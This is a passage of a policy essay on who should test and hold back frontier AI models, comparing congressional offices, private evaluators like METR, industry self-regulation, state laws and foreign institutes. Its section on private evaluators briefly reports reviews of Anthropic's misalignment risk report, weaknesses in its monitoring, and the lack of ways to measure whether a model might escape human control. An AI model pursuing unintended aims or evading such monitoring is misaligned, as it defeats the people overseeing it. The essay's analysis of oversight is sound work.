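The office would also depend on whichever party controlled Congress. From 1972 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1984 the OTA published a paper concluding that a near-perfect defense against nuclear missiles, a project Reagan championed, was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The paper angered the administration, but the OTA survived until 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress stopped its funding. Critics called it slow, and its major studies did often take more than a year. In 2025, while the GAO was finding that the Trump administration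 had illegally withheld money, a House committee voted to cut the GAO's budget almost in half, although Congress eventually kept it about level.

### Private evaluators and the access they get

Testing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, shows how much an outside tester's findings depend on access. In June 2026, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5, mostly without inside information (METR, 2026). The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

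In October METR saw more, including examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The unpublished examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. They relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

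By November, METR also had extensive private data from Anthropic. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider using only the public product could hardly have established this.

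Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for giving critics access, but they also decided who got it and on what terms. METR initially got two days on the premises to investigate the behavior of OpenAI's agents, and it filled gaps in its data only because OpenAI invited it back twice. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and, according to the editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026), has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that redactions were made.

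Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. These ties are a good reason for stricter rules, but METR's findings were not lenient.

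Fathom, a nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organizations, which would check developers against goals the government sets. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that Fathom supported, would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would attract companies, but it would also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier. State proposals have mostly made verification voluntary, while the June draft of the FRONTIER Act made it compulsory for the most powerful models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that if a verifier found one of these models too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The article argues for private verifiers over a larger government laboratory on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet.

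That is a reason to let several groups experiment, but also to distrust their certificates. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator can reliably check whether a company monitors its training runs, but must still rely largely on judgment to decide whether the company's models are safe.

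Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, proposes that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. This would give officials fewer chances to single out a model, but a company could pass more easily by promising less. The administration is also turning to private auditors. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. If developers choose and pay the auditors, they will have influence over them. The White House will also have influence if it decides which auditors are acceptable.

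### A self-regulator for the industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it. The SEC approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

An AI version of FINRA could hire experts at industry salaries and update its tests quickly. But FINRA draws on thousands of firms, most of which have little to gain from the failure of any one other. In a body run by half a dozen AI developers, companies would be judging their direct rivals or going easy on each other. Even a large self-regulator can miss a powerful member's misconduct. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been vice chairman of FINRA's predecessor. The SEC also missed his fraud, despite repeated warnings.

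The Constitution also limits what a private regulator may do. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Since 1940 it has accepted private bodies that assist a government agency and remain under its authority. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA wanted to expel, argued that FINRA had exceeded that role. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would destroy the firm in the meantime. The court did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials exercise government power and need a constitutional appointment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

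An AI self-regulator might likewise have to wait for review by a government official, whom the president could dismiss, before imposing a hold, at least if the hold could ruin the developer. Self-regulation therefore gives the White House less direct control over testing and rule-writing, but the more power a private body has, the more closely a presidential appointee must supervise it.

### State regulators

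California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law lets the state block a model release.

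California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report for Governor Gavin Newsom that recommends independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency shutdown orders, and state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January.

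A president has no say over who holds these state offices, but the officeholders are politicians too. In October 2024, members of the California Coastal Commission criticized Elon Musk's politics before voting against more rocket launches by his company SpaceX. SpaceX sued, and even Governor Newsom, a Democrat, sided with Musk. Musk also controls xAI, so a California regulator with shutdown powers could likewise be accused of political bias. States also generally lack access to the classified information that federal testers use.

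Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel them by itself. The June 2026 federal draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), did not consider it clearly better than no bill.

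By late November the revised FRONTIER Act had become a federal minimum that states could exceed. As of early December Congress has not overridden either state's law, but a later compromise could still override both in exchange for a federal regulator. That would remove an outside check while giving the president's appointees more power.

### Foreign testers

A foreign institute can expose a slanted American finding by testing the same model. This kind of duplication has worked in aviation. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the plane within a day and European regulators followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had left much of the plane's safety certification to Boeing employees, said it saw no basis to ground the plane, then reversed itself on March 13. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the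 plane about ten weeks after the FAA did.

Those regulators could close their own airspace. The British AI institute, by contrast, tests models before release only because developers agree to it, as Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. The EU can demand access to models sold in Europe, but not to one that a developer offers only in the US. Washington can also cut off foreign testers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic barred all foreign nationals from the two models. On its face, this shut out British government scientists when a second opinion from abroad would have been most useful.

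Foreign governments' findings may also be biased, because they have their own companies to promote and trade deals to protect, but a British minister, for example, has little reason to share an American president's grudges.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block releases and internal training runs, but would have to use a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei also suggested making companies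 wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.

OpenAI has been vaguer about enforcement. The evaluator in its June proposal could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's leaders published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) observes that the OpenAI essay gave the government no role and describes Amodei's plan as close to a license to train.

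That license would make bias harder to catch, because people outside the company and the regulator may never learn that a canceled training run was planned. When a government holds back a finished model, outsiders can at least compare it with rival products.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small ones, especially those making custom models for businesses, can't. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates for its own testing plan partly support his argument. They come to roughly $2 million per evaluation, which is 10% of annual revenue for a startup earning $20 million but 0.04% for a company earning $5 billion.

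Amodei's principles are about frontier models, though, so a startup that adapts an older model would not have to pay if the law defined "frontier" carefully. The waiting period would also apply first to the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Extending the rules to those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

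Others share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but want more regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Anthropic's leaked October draft gives them some evidence. Hashim thought it read as though the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Six weeks later Amodei took a tougher line, arguing that states should be free to exceed most federal rules and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

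Sacks's own position does not solve the problem of industry influence. In September he said it was up to developers to make their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That would leave companies with more control over safety than a rule they helped to write would.

### Industry pressure and political pressure

Commercial and political pressure distort findings differently. A company nearly always wants a lenient report on its own model, so a private evaluator's criticism of a company it depends on is more believable than its praise. A politician may want a lenient report on an ally or a harsh one on an opponent, so readers need to know the company's relationship with the government to judge a public body's finding.

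Industry pressure is easier to reduce through better rules. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment suggests that an auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also far easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model.

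Choosing a licensed evaluator by random draw would also stop the White House from picking a friendly one. But the government would still decide who gets a license, and with so few qualified groups, the draw might include only three or four. Congress can't protect a federal regulator from political pressure in a similar way, because it can't stop the president from dismissing the regulator's head. Private evaluators are therefore better suited than a federal regulator to producing evidence, provided that companies don't select them, but they are poorly suited to imposing holds because voters can't remove them.

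### Several weak bodies or one strong one

Suppose pressure has a 20% chance of corrupting any one body's finding on a model. If three bodies test the model and face unrelated pressures, the chance that all three findings are corrupted is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance of a problem that misleads every tester, such as a developer giving them all a doctored version of the model, the chance that all three findings are unreliable rises to about 5.8%. A fourth body would reduce it only to about 5.2%. Once there are a few testers, giving them separate access, money and methods is more useful than adding another.

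The benefit also depends on who can stop a model. Suppose that each body recognizes a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly judges a safe one dangerous 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who can impose a hold | Dangerous models held | Safe models held by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |

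Requiring two of the three bodies to agree improves on a single body in both respects. If American states gained shutdown powers, however, each regulator could act alone. California could issue an order against a company that federal regulators had cleared, but its approval could not lift a federal hold. Extra regulators therefore protect the public when a president is too lenient with a friend's model, but do little for a company he wants to punish. A contrary test result that the company can show to a judge would help it more.

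Having several testers also takes time. Three 30-day reviews, one after another, would delay a model by 90 days. If the testers work simultaneously, the delay is as long as the slowest review, but the developer has to support three teams at once, and the few people able to do this work are divided among them. Sharing one set of test results would take less work, but a single error could then mislead all the testers.

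Congress could keep most of the benefit by letting many bodies test and publish their results while leaving federal holds to one official. The testers would work during the same 30 days, and the official would have to explain in writing why she rejected any result that contradicted her decision. States could keep a narrow emergency power, with a short time limit and a quick hearing in federal court when a state's order conflicts with a federal clearance.
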